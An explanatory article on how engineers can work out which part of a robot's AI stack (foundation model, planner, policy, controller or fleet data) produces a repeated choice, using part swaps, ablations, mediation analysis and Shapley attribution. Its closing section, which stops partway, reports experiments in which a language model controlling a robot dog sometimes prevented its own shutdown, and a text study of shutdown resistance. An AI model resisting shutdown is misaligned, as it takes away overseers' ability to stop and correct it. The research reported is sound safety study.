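# Which part of a robot its apparent preferences come from: foundation model, planner, policy or fleet data

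## The parts of a robot and what counts as an apparent preference

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language usually runs several AI systems at once. A large general-purpose model interprets the words and camera images, a planner breaks the job into steps, a learned policy turns each step into movements, and a fast controller drives the motors and keeps the robot balanced. The parts may come from different makers and training data, and engineers often replace one while keeping the rest. Many humanoid robots divide the work between two models, one for planning and one for movement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

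Robots of this kind regularly face choices that their instructions do not settle. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "bring a mug" when two clean mugs are on the counter, a blue one on the left and a white one on the right. Either would do, but over some weeks the household notices that the robot takes the blue mug on the left far more often. An *apparent preference* is a repeated choice like this among options that the robot's task leaves open, and the term does not assume that the robot wants anything. An owner who wants to get rid of the habit needs to know which part produces it. The cause could be a stiff right shoulder, which a new prompt will not fix, or a language model that keeps naming the blue mug first, which a new arm will not fix.

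### From the instruction to the motors

A *foundation model* is a large model pretrained on broad data. In a robot, it is a language model or a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a family of three models, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor on 10 November. The VLM in the July family is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning). It builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, with extra training data on robotics-related reasoning (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, 2026). It accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move the robot itself. It can write that a blue mug stands on the left, or write a call to another program that moves the robot.

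The *planner* turns an instruction into subgoals and decides when to move on or retry; some papers call it an orchestrator. ER 2 acts as the planner when a developer gives it a prompt, a video feed and a list of tools. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how developers declare movement models and navigation interfaces as tools, which ER 2 calls one after another while monitoring progress on video. For the mug, the calls might be "walk to the counter", "pick up the blue mug" and "carry it to the table". The second call already specifies blue, although the user left the colour open.

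The foundation model and planner are therefore hard to tell apart in this design. One program does both jobs, and the prompt, tools and loop around it make it a planner. Monitoring errors matter too. If the planner wrongly registers a failed grasp, it may send the robot to the other mug. When Google's engineers had ER 2 sort video frames into five bands of task progress, it got 57.4% right.

The next part is the *policy*, a learned mapping from observations, and usually an instruction, to robot movements. Most current policies for general-purpose robots are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are built on a VLM and trained to produce movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one that takes a text instruction, camera images and the robot's own joint readings, and outputs numbers that specify actions. A VLA typically produces a "chunk", a short run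 of future movements, before taking in new observations. Some VLAs contain an *action expert*, a separate network that generates the movements from what the vision-language part has computed. In GR00T N1.7, the open humanoid model that NVIDIA (2026) released in April, the action expert is a 32-layer diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a motor command.

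The *controller* is the fast, lowest layer that turns movement targets into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran Google's on-device VLA on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy set target angles for the arms and hands and a walking speed and heading for the legs, and a separate learned controller computed the commands for every joint. They note that the same action chunk can produce different physical outcomes, depending on delay, contact and how closely the body follows its targets.

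*Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes a stack of three numbered layers. System 2 interprets the scene and the language, System 1 is the policy, and System 0 is the controller. System 0 receives joint positions, body motion and the targets from System 1. It receives no camera images or language instructions, so it can't tell a mug from a lamp.

| Part | Receives | Outputs | How often it runs |
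|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (foundation model and planner) | Text, images, video, audio | Text, including calls to tools | Works on a live stream; Google gives no rate |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device on the G1 (policy) | Instruction, camera images, joint readings | Joint targets and walking commands | Once per 1.6-second chunk |
| Helix System 2 (foundation model) | Images, robot state, instruction | A vector of numbers that encodes the current goal | 7 to 9 times a second in the original Helix |
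| Helix 02 System 1 (policy) | Head and palm cameras, touch, joint readings, System 2's vector | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 times a second |
| Helix 02 System 0 (controller) | Joint readings, body motion, System 1's targets | Motor commands | 1,000 times a second |
| GR00T N1.7 (policy with a VLM inside) | Instruction, camera images, joint readings | A chunk of actions | 8 to 25 times a second |

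The number for System 2 comes from *Helix*, Figure's 2025 announcement of the first version, because Figure gives none for Helix 02. The range for GR00T comes from Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, where engineers ran the model on one of NVIDIA's onboard robot computers, first unmodified and then heavily optimised.

### Separate programs and regions of one network

Makers tend to present the stack as a whole. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the planner and the VLA as specialists that operate as one system, and Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system. These descriptions do not show whether the parts can be removed one at a time, and the three designs differ a good deal in this respect.

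Google's planner and policy are separate programs, so an engineer can read the planner's instructions and replace the policy that receives them. If an instruction mentions "the blue mug", those words will be in the record. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a real VLA, a simulated one, and a human operating the robot remotely.

Helix is a mixed case. In the original version, System 2 and System 1 ran as separate processes on separate graphics processors, and System 1 read System 2's latest vector from shared memory. But Figure had trained the two together, passing corrections from System 1's movements back into System 2, so only that System 1 can use the vector. Nobody can read "blue mug" directly from it, and if an engineer replaced System 2 with an unrelated VLM, the arms would move nonsensically. System 0 is more separate, because Figure trained it entirely in simulation to follow recorded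 human motion.

In GR00T N1.7, the boundary between foundation model and policy is inside a single model of about 3 billion parameters. The vision-language part is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which users download separately, but the loading code removes the top 12 of its 28 language layers. The action expert takes internal values from the last remaining layer as input, rather than generated text. Replacing the foundation model therefore means replacing part of the policy and retraining the rest to fit. GR00T also needs a separate program beneath it to control balance.

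A foundation model can thus appear twice in one robot, once as the planner and again inside the policy. Google's on-device VLA is built on Gemma, a smaller relative of Gemini. If such a robot favours blue mugs, attributing the preference to "the language model" is incomplete without specifying which one. Other robots may have no pretrained language model in their policy. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure started Helix 2.5 (September 2026) from random weights and trained it on the company's own recordings of human behaviour. Helix 02 had started from a pretrained VLM.

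### Instructions, failures and chance

If the user says "bring the blue mug" and the robot brings it, the robot has followed an instruction, which is no evidence of a preference. Behavior that follows an instruction the user never sees is harder to classify. For example, a manufacturer might write in the planner's prompt that the robot should take the nearest suitable object. If the user asks only for a mug, repeatedly choosing the nearest one still counts as an apparent preference because the user didn't specify which mug to bring, and the prompt is the explanation for it.

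A failure is an outcome that the task rules out, such as returning with a bowl or dropping the mug. Failures can also make a robot seem to have a preference it doesn't have. For example, a robot might reach for a blue mug and a white mug equally often but succeed on 90% of its grasps at the blue one and 60% of those at the white one, which has a thinner handle. In 100 attempts, it would deliver 45 blue mugs and 30 white ones. A useful record includes both first reaches and deliveries, because someone who counted only deliveries would conclude that the robot favors blue.

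A robot's choices can also vary by chance. The planner may sample its words from several likely continuations, and an action expert like GR00T's starts every chunk of actions from fresh noise, so the same robot in the same kitchen may act differently each time. Choosing the blue mug in seven of ten trials is therefore very weak evidence of a preference, because a robot with no preference would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about a third of the time. Choosing it in 70 of 100 trials is much stronger evidence, because a robot with no preference would produce a split at least that lopsided in fewer than one in ten thousand sets of 100 trials.

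### Checking that the preference exists

Four checks are the minimum before anyone goes looking for a cause.

An apparent preference should be tested over repeated trials. NVIDIA's guide to the GR00T platform offers a nearly usable standard, although it is meant for measuring success rates. NVIDIA advises that a single run is only a quick test, and that a representative figure takes 100 complete episodes, or 1,000 for a stronger estimate. A robot indifferent to mug colour will usually choose the blue mug between 40 and 60 times in 100 trials, and between 469 and 531 times in 1,000. The trials also have to differ a little, because a policy without much randomness may repeat one movement a hundred times in an identical scene, which amounts to one observation. Shifting the mugs by a few centimetres or changing the arm's starting position makes the count more informative.

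Success rates cannot replace this count. The sample evaluation in NVIDIA's guide prints the share of successful episodes and the share in which the object moved. A robot that always took the blue mug and one that alternated between mugs would both score 100% on each measure.

If the blue mug is always on the left, the household can't tell whether the robot is choosing by colour or by side. They can test this by swapping the two mugs. Suppose the robot took the blue mug in 90% of trials when it was on the left. If it still takes the blue mug in 90% of trials when it is on the right, colour (or something that goes with colour) matters and side does not. If the figure drops to 10%, the robot was choosing the left side all along. A figure of 60% suggests that both matter, because averaged over the two arrangements, the robot takes the blue mug 75% of the time and the left-hand mug 65% of the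 time.

Changing the objects can test whether a robot that tends to pick a blue mug over a white one is responding to colour. Blue and white mugs from a real cupboard will also differ in weight, shape, shine and handle. Using two mugs of the same model in different colours removes most of those differences, and two identical white mugs differ only in position. If the robot stops favouring blue once the shapes match, it was responding to one of the other differences rather than to colour.

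Rewording the instruction tests whether a preference depends on the phrasing. "Fetch me a cup", "get something for coffee" and the same request in Spanish all leave the choice of mug to the robot. If the robot shows the same preference with each wording, the preference reflects how it handles mugs. A preference that appears only with "bring a mug" depends on that phrase and should be described that narrowly.

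A leaning that fails the second or third check may still be a real preference for something else, such as the left side or thick handles. Describing the preference correctly matters because a search for the source of a colour preference will fail if the robot simply reaches left.

### Location and origin

Asking where an apparent preference comes from can mean asking about its location or its origin. The *location* is the running part, or combination of parts, whose replacement changes the robot's choice. The *origin* is the training data, prompt or design decision that made the part behave as it does.

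NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) is a version of GR00T tuned to put an apple on a plate, using 402 demonstrations in which people steered a Unitree G1 with a headset. Suppose those people had nearly always approached the apple from the left, and the tuned robot did the same. This apparent preference would be located in the policy, since another policy in the same robot would approach differently, but it would originate in the habits of the people who gave the demonstrations.

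*Fleet data* means demonstrations and operating records pooled from many robots to train a shared model. An apparent preference can originate in this data, but it is located in a part whose weights the data shaped, because the data itself isn't used when the arm reaches for the mug. Testing whether a preference came from fleet data therefore requires retraining that part on different data and comparing the results.

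Figure's work on Helix 2.5 has the right design for such a test. According to Infobae, the company trained two policies with the same architecture, settings and task data. One started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on recordings of human behaviour. In blind evaluations in unfamiliar surroundings, the policy without pretraining completed 9% of trials and the pretrained one completed 56%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. They show that a competence can come from pretraining data, but they measure success at housework, not preferences. If Figure had also counted which toy each robot picked up first, comparing the two policies could have shown whether that choice came from the recordings.

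One part of a robot can cause a habit that is stored in another. In its guide, NVIDIA tells developers to choose the balance controller before they collect demonstrations, because the controller helps to produce the joint targets that the policy later learns from. If that controller made it awkward to reach to the right, the people giving demonstrations might favour the left, and the policy would learn to do the same. The policy would keep this habit even if a better controller were installed afterwards.

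Every part of the stack could explain why the robot picks the blue mug over the white one, and the explanations look alike to someone watching from the kitchen table. When asked which mug to fetch, the foundation model may name the blue one because it tends to mention the more colourful object first. The planner may take a list of visible mugs and pass on the first entry, whichever model wrote the list. The policy may receive only "pick up the mug" and reach left because the mug usually stood there in its demonstrations. The controller may handle reaches to the right badly, so that attempts at the white mug stall and the retry goes to the blue one.

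The training data may explain how the habit began. The operators who recorded demonstrations across a fleet of kitchens may have had a blue mug in their standard kit and kept it on the left. Even so, the habit could now be in the policy, in the planner if its maker trained it on the same recordings, or in both.

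## How swapping and removing parts can locate a preference

The basic way to separate these explanations is to change one part of the robot, keep everything else fixed, and compare how often it takes the blue mug before and after. Suppose the household's robot takes the blue mug in 90% of trials with its original planner and in 50% with another, while the mugs, the wording, the policy and the controller stay the same. The change of planner then accounts for the 40-point difference, and an engineer can conclude this without knowing how either planner works inside.

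On a physical robot, other conditions can change unnoticed between trials. Batteries run down, grippers wear and the light moves across the counter, so testing one planner in the morning and the other after lunch also changes the light. Choosing the planner at random before each trial spreads such changes over both planners. The engineer should also record the trials in which the robot reaches for neither mug, because a change that makes the robot freeze can look like a change of preference.

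### Swaps, ablations and oracles

A *swap* replaces one part with another that does the same job. It tests whether the robot would choose differently with the new part, so the result depends on the replacement as well as the original.

An *ablation* removes or blanks a part, an input or some of the training data. If the planner is a separate program, an engineer can remove it and send "bring a mug" straight to the policy. A robot that still takes the blue mug 90% of the time doesn't need the planner for its preference. If the rate falls to 50%, the preference depended on the planner, at least in that robot.

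An *oracle* is a stand-in that supplies correct output for one part, such as a human planner or the simulator's true state. Oracles are good for separating preferences from mistakes. If the vision-language model often mistakes the white mug for a bowl, the robot will favour the blue mug for a reason unrelated to colour, and this bias will disappear once the simulator supplies the correct labels. An oracle planner is harder to use because either mug is a correct choice. A human who names one introduces a human preference, while a human who says "pick up a mug" leaves the choice to the policy. A better stand-in would be a planner that flips a coin to decide which mug to name.

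Researchers already combine swapping and removing parts to study competence. *RoboHiMan* (2025), a benchmark for long manipulation tasks, tests a policy with a rule-based planner and with no planner, where the policy receives the original instruction. The same setup would work for preferences if researchers counted choices instead of completed tasks.

### Routes through the planner and around it

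A single change can affect the robot's choice through more than one part of the system. When someone moves the blue mug from the right side of the counter to the left, the planner's input changes, and it may write a different subgoal. The images from the policy's own cameras also change, so the policy may reach differently even if the subgoal stays the same.

Causal mediation analysis separates such routes. Most of the field uses the definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013; first appeared in 2001). Pearl took one of the central ideas from the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who formalised it in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

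For the mugs, let Y(position, text) be the share of trials in which the robot takes the blue mug, given the blue mug's position and the subgoal text the policy receives. Let T(left) and T(right) be the texts the planner writes when the blue mug is on the left or right. The numbers in the table describe an invented robot. Its planner writes "pick up the blue mug" 80% of the time when that mug is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right, and otherwise writes "pick up a mug". Its policy always takes a mug of the colour named in the text. If the text names no colour, the policy takes the left-hand mug 70% of the time.

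| Effect of moving the blue mug from right to left | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(left, T(left)) − Y(right, T(right)) | 94% − 44% = 50 points |
| Controlled direct effect, text fixed at "pick up a mug" | Y(left, text) − Y(right, text) | 70% − 30% = 40 points |
| Controlled direct effect, text fixed at "pick up the blue mug" | Y(left, text) − Y(right, text) | 100% − 100% = 0 points |
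| Natural direct effect | Y(left, T(right)) − Y(right, T(right)) | 76% − 44% = 32 points |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(right, T(left)) − Y(right, T(right)) | 86% − 44% = 42 points |

The controlled direct effect is the effect of moving the mug while holding the text at one chosen sentence, and it depends heavily on which sentence is chosen. The natural direct effect is the effect of moving the mug while giving the policy the texts the planner would have written for the old arrangement. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the texts and leaving the mug where it was.

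The direct and indirect effects add up to 74 points, although the total effect is 50. Pearl showed that the two sum to the total in linear systems, but not necessarily in others. They overlap in this robot because once the planner has named the blue mug, the policy's bias toward the left no longer affects the choice. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the preference went through the planner.

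Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Measuring the drug's natural direct effect would require giving each patient the drug while holding aspirin at the level that the same patient takes without it, and researchers usually can't test one patient both ways. Natural effects are easier to measure in robots. An engineer can record the planner's texts with the mugs in one arrangement and replay them to the policy with the mugs in the other, and a simulator can restore the starting scene exactly.

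### Two planners and two policies

Replaying texts shows which route an influence takes. An engineer can find out which parts a preference depends on by building and testing a robot with each combination of the available parts. Planners A and B and policies 1 and 2 give four robots. The household owns A1. The table shows the share of trials in which each robot takes the blue mug in two invented cases.

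| Robot | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A, policy 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Planner B, policy 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Planner A, policy 2 | 88% | 52% |
| Planner B, policy 2 | 52% | 50% |

In case one, using planner A instead of B adds 40 points with policy 1 and 36 with policy 2, an average of 38. Using policy 1 instead of 2 adds 2 points with planner A and subtracts 2 with planner B, an average of zero. The preference appears with planner A under either policy, so it comes from the planner.

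In case two, the preference depends on the combination of planner A and policy 1, but an engineer who tested only the robots in the first two rows would again blame the planner, because those rows are the same as in case one. Starting from B2, installing planner A alone raises the rate by 2 points and installing policy 1 alone doesn't change it, but installing both raises it by 40. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one part depends on which other part is present. Its size is the planner's effect with policy 1 minus its effect with policy 2, which is 40 minus 2, or 38 points. In case one the same subtraction gives 4.

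The direction of the test also changes what people conclude from case two. If one team replaces the planner in the household's robot and another replaces the policy, both see the preference disappear, and each can conclude that the part it replaced is the source. Two teams that start from B2 and add only planner A or only policy 1 would both report that their part has no effect. All four measurements are correct, and under the definition of location used here, the preference lies in the combination of planner A and policy 1.

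More than one mechanism could produce these numbers. Planner A might name the blue mug in its instruction, which policy 1 follows and policy 2 does not. Or planner A might tell the robot to grip the mug by its handle, without mentioning colour, and policy 1 might pick the blue mug because its handle sticks out further. Most people would say the planner chose blue in the first case, but in the second neither part has anything to do with colour on its own. Both cases give the same four rates, so we have to read what planner A wrote to tell them apart.

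### Dividing the credit

A manufacturer may still want one number for each part's contribution. That number is usually the *Shapley value*, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies the rule to causal systems, using a method much like part-swapping. The method replaces the mechanisms that produce an outcome one at a time, measures how much each replacement changes the outcome, and averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. Averaging is necessary because any single order would make the division arbitrary, as *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) points out.

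Going from B2 to A1 in case two, there are only two orders:

| Order of replacement | Planner's contribution | Policy's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first (B2, A2, A1) | 2 points | 38 points |
| Policy first (B2, B1, A1) | 40 points | 0 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21 points | 19 points |

Neither the planner nor the policy leans towards blue by more than 2 points without the other. The Shapley values, 21 for the planner and 19 for the policy, divide all 40 points fairly, but they are misleading as a description of the robot because they make it sound as if each part leans towards blue by about 20 points by itself.

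Two robots can have the same Shapley values and still need different repairs. Another invented robot takes the blue mug 50% of the time as B2, 71% as A2, 69% as B1 and 90% as A1. Its planner adds 21 points whichever policy is installed, and its policy adds 19 whichever planner is installed, so the Shapley values are exactly the same as in case two. In case two, replacing either part removes the preference, but in this additive robot, replacing only one leaves the rate at about 70%, so the owner has to replace both.

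*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer combinations of parts than the Shapley method because it uses only one order, following the direction of cause and effect. In a robot the planner comes before the policy, so going from B2 to A1, the method attributes 2 points to the planner and 38 to the policy. Going from A1 to B2, it attributes the whole 40-point fall to the planner. The Shapley method needs every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so four parts with one replacement each make 16 robots. With two parts, an engineer has to measure all four rates to calculate the Shapley values, and might as well publish the rates.

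### How many trials a comparison needs

Robot trials are slow, so people are tempted to run too few. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance, called *power*, of detecting a real one. For two rates p and q, the number of trials needed in each condition is roughly 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)². When the rates are near 50%, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 100 trials per condition, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar figure of 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%. Detecting a 2-point difference, like the one between A2 and B2 in case two, would take nearly 10,000 trials per robot.

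Testing all four robots is an efficient way to estimate a part's average effect, because every robot contributes to the comparison. About 50 trials per robot can detect a 20-point average effect of the planner. Detecting a 20-point interaction takes nearly 200 trials per robot, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and its estimate is therefore noisier. About 50 per robot are enough to detect the 38-point interaction in case two. When a part seems to have no effect, the trials can rule out only large enough effects. With 100 trials per robot in case one, the estimate of the policy's average effect would be zero, give or take 8 points.

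Published robot comparisons often use few trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). There is still an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

An engineer can reduce the number of trials by testing two robots on the same sequence of mug placements and comparing their choices pair by pair. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs can establish a 20-point difference between policies, though the number depends on how often the two disagree. For preferences, pairing greatly reduces the number of trials only when a given placement tends to push both robots towards the same mug, and makes almost no difference when their choices are unrelated. A sequential test, like the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025),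 can also reduce the number of trials by stopping early when the difference is obvious.

Running more trials cannot make up for testing too few mugs. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the relevant sample size for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects. Similarly, 1,000 trials with one blue mug and one white mug give strong evidence about the robot's preference between those two mugs, but only weak evidence about whether it prefers blue.

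### Swaps that researchers have run

No published study appears to have run a complete planner-by-policy swap and measured a robot's preference. The studies that come closest measured task performance.

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) changed one component at a time in a standard configuration of a simulated two-armed tabletop robot, running 200 trials on each task. Replacing the planner with a smaller or larger model of the same family made little difference. On tasks with several steps, success stayed between 52% and 58% as long as the planner reasoned before answering. Replacing the policy had a much larger effect. With a smaller policy that had extra training in the simulator, success on those tasks fell from 52% to 7.5%.

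The planning side mattered much more once the policy could reliably carry out commands. When the researchers installed a scripted policy that carried out short commands almost perfectly and tested it on difficult multi-step tasks, the full system succeeded about 95% of the time. Removing planning components, such as the memory or the scene description, could then reduce success to nearly zero. Changing one part at a time around a single configuration can miss this kind of interaction. The success figures also don't show which part a preference comes from.

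Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built something close to the full grid in *RobotAgentBench*, pairing three planners, each a commercial coding agent, with four learned policies in simulated homes. Google's Antigravity CLI improved the policies most, and with the planner held fixed, a policy called InternVLA-A1.5 did best. In some tasks, the robot hears a requirement, such as a sweet cola without sugar, and touches the object it selects. InternVLA-A1.5 touched the right object in 10.8% of trials on its own and in 40% when OpenAI's Codex planned for it. These scores measure understanding, because every request has a right answer. If the request were changed to "pick a drink", the same count of touches would measure an apparent preference. With 30 trials per task for each combination, though, only differences of about 35 points or more would be reliably detectable on a single task.

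One experiment did measure an open choice. *APT* (2026), a paper about training VLAs in two stages, compared several policies in a scene with four cans and the instruction "Move any can to the bowl". A policy trained in the ordinary single stage took the red can 61% of the time and the black one 36%, which leaves 3% for the other two. The two-stage policy chose each of the four cans at least some of the time. No planner was involved, so the single-stage policy's apparent preference was in the policy itself. Because the experiment used only one scene, it can't show whether that policy favoured the cans' colours or their positions.

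Both policies shifted towards a particular can when the instruction named it. In a full robot, much of the difference between the policies would therefore disappear if the planner always named a can, but would show if the planner passed on "any can". This interaction between planner and policy is a reason to expect that real robots will sometimes resemble case two.

### Where the method can mislead

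A replacement part brings its own preferences. If planner B favours white, installing it might take the rate from 90% to 10%, and the 80-point fall would overstate planner A's lean. If B favours blue as strongly as A does, the rate won't change and the swap won't reveal A's preference. Mao and colleagues found such habits when they compared the instructions that their planners wrote in ten episodes each. Antigravity CLI wrote short instructions with few details about how to carry them out, whereas Codex often specified which hand to use. Household tasks usually don't specify a hand, and the choice can determine which mug is easier to reach. Testing several replacements, including the coin-flipping planner, makes it less likely that one replacement's habits will be mistaken for the original's.

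Some parts, like Figure's System 1 and System 2, cannot be exchanged cleanly because their makers trained them together, and a failure after such a swap would not be evidence about preferences. Joint training can also change the result of an ablation. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports a robot system whose planner and policy adapted to each other over three rounds of training. Switching off its ability to replan after a failure lowered its success rate by about 6 points before those rounds but only 3 afterwards, because the rest of the system then relied on replanning less.

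A swap can also weaken the connection between parts. When Hu and colleagues trained π0.5, a widely used VLA, further on a single instruction, it became less responsive to other instructions, and the whole robot's success rate fell from 73% to 32%. If planner A had been naming the blue mug, its influence would have shrunk after such a change, even though the planner was unchanged. In some robots the connection is weak from the start. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines a robot in which the endpoint chosen by the planner barely affected the movement until the researchers modified the system. Swapping planners before that change would have made little difference to the robot's behavior, whatever the planners preferred.

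Removing something may stop the robot from working. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that blanking the instruction to π0.5 lowered its success rate in two sets of simulated tasks. The rate fell from 91% to 31.6% where the scene made the task fairly obvious, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where the scene allowed several tasks. A mug experiment with so many failures might leave few choices to count, and the robot would have made them in a condition it never meets in normal use.

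Removing a robot's planner removes any preference the planner had, but it also changes the instructions the policy receives and when the policy starts and stops. Even a robot that keeps working without its planner is therefore not a neutral baseline. In one comparison in *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), the policy π0.5 succeeded 50.7% of the time alone and between 40% and 44.7% of the time when one of three planners called it as a tool. In another, it succeeded 28.4% of the time alone and between 36.2% and 48.4% with a planner.

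A subtler problem is that a robot works in a closed loop, acting, looking again and acting on what it sees, so a small early difference can alter everything that follows. Suppose a new policy makes the robot stop 20 centimetres further to the left when it walks to the counter. The blue mug then appears closer in the planner's next image, and the planner names it. The swap has changed the robot's choice, and in that sense the preference is partly located in the policy, although the planner made the selection and had the same inclination before the swap. In a real system in *RobotAgentBench*, the policy's choice depends on the planner instead. The planner uses ordinary program code to move the gripper near an object before the learned policy completes the grasp, so the planner has largely settled which object the policy will take.

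Mediation analysis is also mathematically harder here. Like other Shapley methods for causal systems, *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) assumes a causal diagram without loops. Such a diagram can represent a robot only if it shows each planning step and each movement separately, in time order. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) shows that with several steps, some natural direct effects have no definite meaning, because it is unclear whether the direct route begins before or after an intermediate event. Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by starting every trial from an identical scene, with the robot already at the counter, and scoring only the first reach. This involves far fewer steps but measures a narrower preference.

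Finally, a preference can persist after one part is replaced because another part also produces it. In an invented third case, A1, B1 and A2 all take the blue mug 90% of the time, and only B2 drops to 50%. Planner A names the blue mug, and policy 1 goes for it whenever nobody names a colour. Replacing either part alone leaves the rate at 90%, so an engineer who tested them separately would conclude that neither causes the preference. The Shapley values are 20 points each, almost the same as in case two, where a single replacement was enough to remove the preference.

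Such backup also occurs inside language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, a stage at which the model combines information from different words, another layer increased its effect and made up some of the loss. Some of the compensation has other causes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to a routine step that rescales the network's internal values, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from components that were already pushing in the opposite direction in the intact model. The size of the disturbance depends on whether researchers set the disabled component's output to zero or to its average value. An engineer who replaces a planner's messages can likewise send the policy an empty text or a typical one, and should try both before concluding that the planner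 had no part in the preference.

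## Choices that come from the foundation model or its prompt

A language model that keeps naming the blue mug can affect the robot only if its output influences the motors. In some robots the model writes a short program that calls perception and movement functions, and in others it writes an objective that a separate program turns into motion. An engineer can read the program or the objective. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), one network handles both language and movement, so there is often no intermediate output that an engineer can read. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), which audits 105 papers on language in robots and similar systems, notes that these learned connections link words and actions more tightly than programs do.

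A weak tendency in the model can become a strong preference in the robot. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning method called SayCan, in which the robot has a fixed set of actions and a language model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task. Suppose the model gives "pick up the blue mug" 31% and "pick up the white mug" 29%. A robot that always carries out the top-scoring action will take the blue mug every time. A robot that chooses randomly between the two mugs in proportion to their scores will take the blue one 52% of the time, a tendency that would probably go undetected in a thousand trials. The two robots use the same model and differ only in the line of code that selects an action from the scores.

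### Changing the model, the prompt or the setting

The *prompt* is everything the model reads before it answers. In a robot, it usually includes the manufacturer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), a list of tools and the user's request.

An engineer can replace the model and keep the prompt. If the robot still picks the blue mug as often, the prompt or a part further down the stack may be responsible, but the two models may also have the same tendency. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which twenty leading models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, so a model from a different company may share the tendency too.

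The engineer can also keep the model and change the prompt. Suppose the description of the grasping tool includes the example "pick up the blue mug", and the model tends to copy it. Changing "blue" to "white" in the example should then switch the robot's preference from blue mugs to white ones. The preference comes from the example, but it also depends on the model's tendency to copy examples.

A quicker test describes two mugs to the model in text alone and asks which one to fetch. This can yield thousands of answers in an afternoon, and failed grasps can't affect the results. A preference that appears in these answers can arise without the robot's body or policy. But a written question leaves out much of the input the model gets in the robot, such as camera images and the record of its earlier actions, so a preference that is missing from the answers may still appear when the model runs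 in the robot.

### A robot dog with an off switch

The best-known physical experiment on a language model's tendencies concerns shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research describes giving a language model control of a robot dog and the task of patrolling a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and issued its movement commands. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" that, when pressed, would make the dog shut down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

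The dog interfered in three of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A dog with a true rate of 52% would interfere three times or fewer in ten trials about one time in seven, so the physical result is consistent with the simulation but doesn't closely confirm it.

A robot with no tendency either way about shutdown would presumably keep patrolling and never interfere, so interfering in 52% of trials is far from indifference, unlike choosing blue mugs 52% of the time.

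When Palisade's prompt explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the behaviour became less common in simulation but did not disappear, so the prompt accounts for some of it. If the model's only task is to patrol, its response to the button is arguably an open choice, and a repeated response counts as an apparent preference. Once the prompt tells the model to allow shutdown, interfering is instead a failure to follow an instruction.

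Neither result shows that the model values staying switched on. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall points out, in an article relayed by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, that a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when the battery runs low because its designers built it to do so. The obvious alternative explanation for the dog's behavior is that the model was trying to continue the patrol, which it can't do once the dog is off.

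### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Most of the evidence on these two explanations comes from text experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model solved maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

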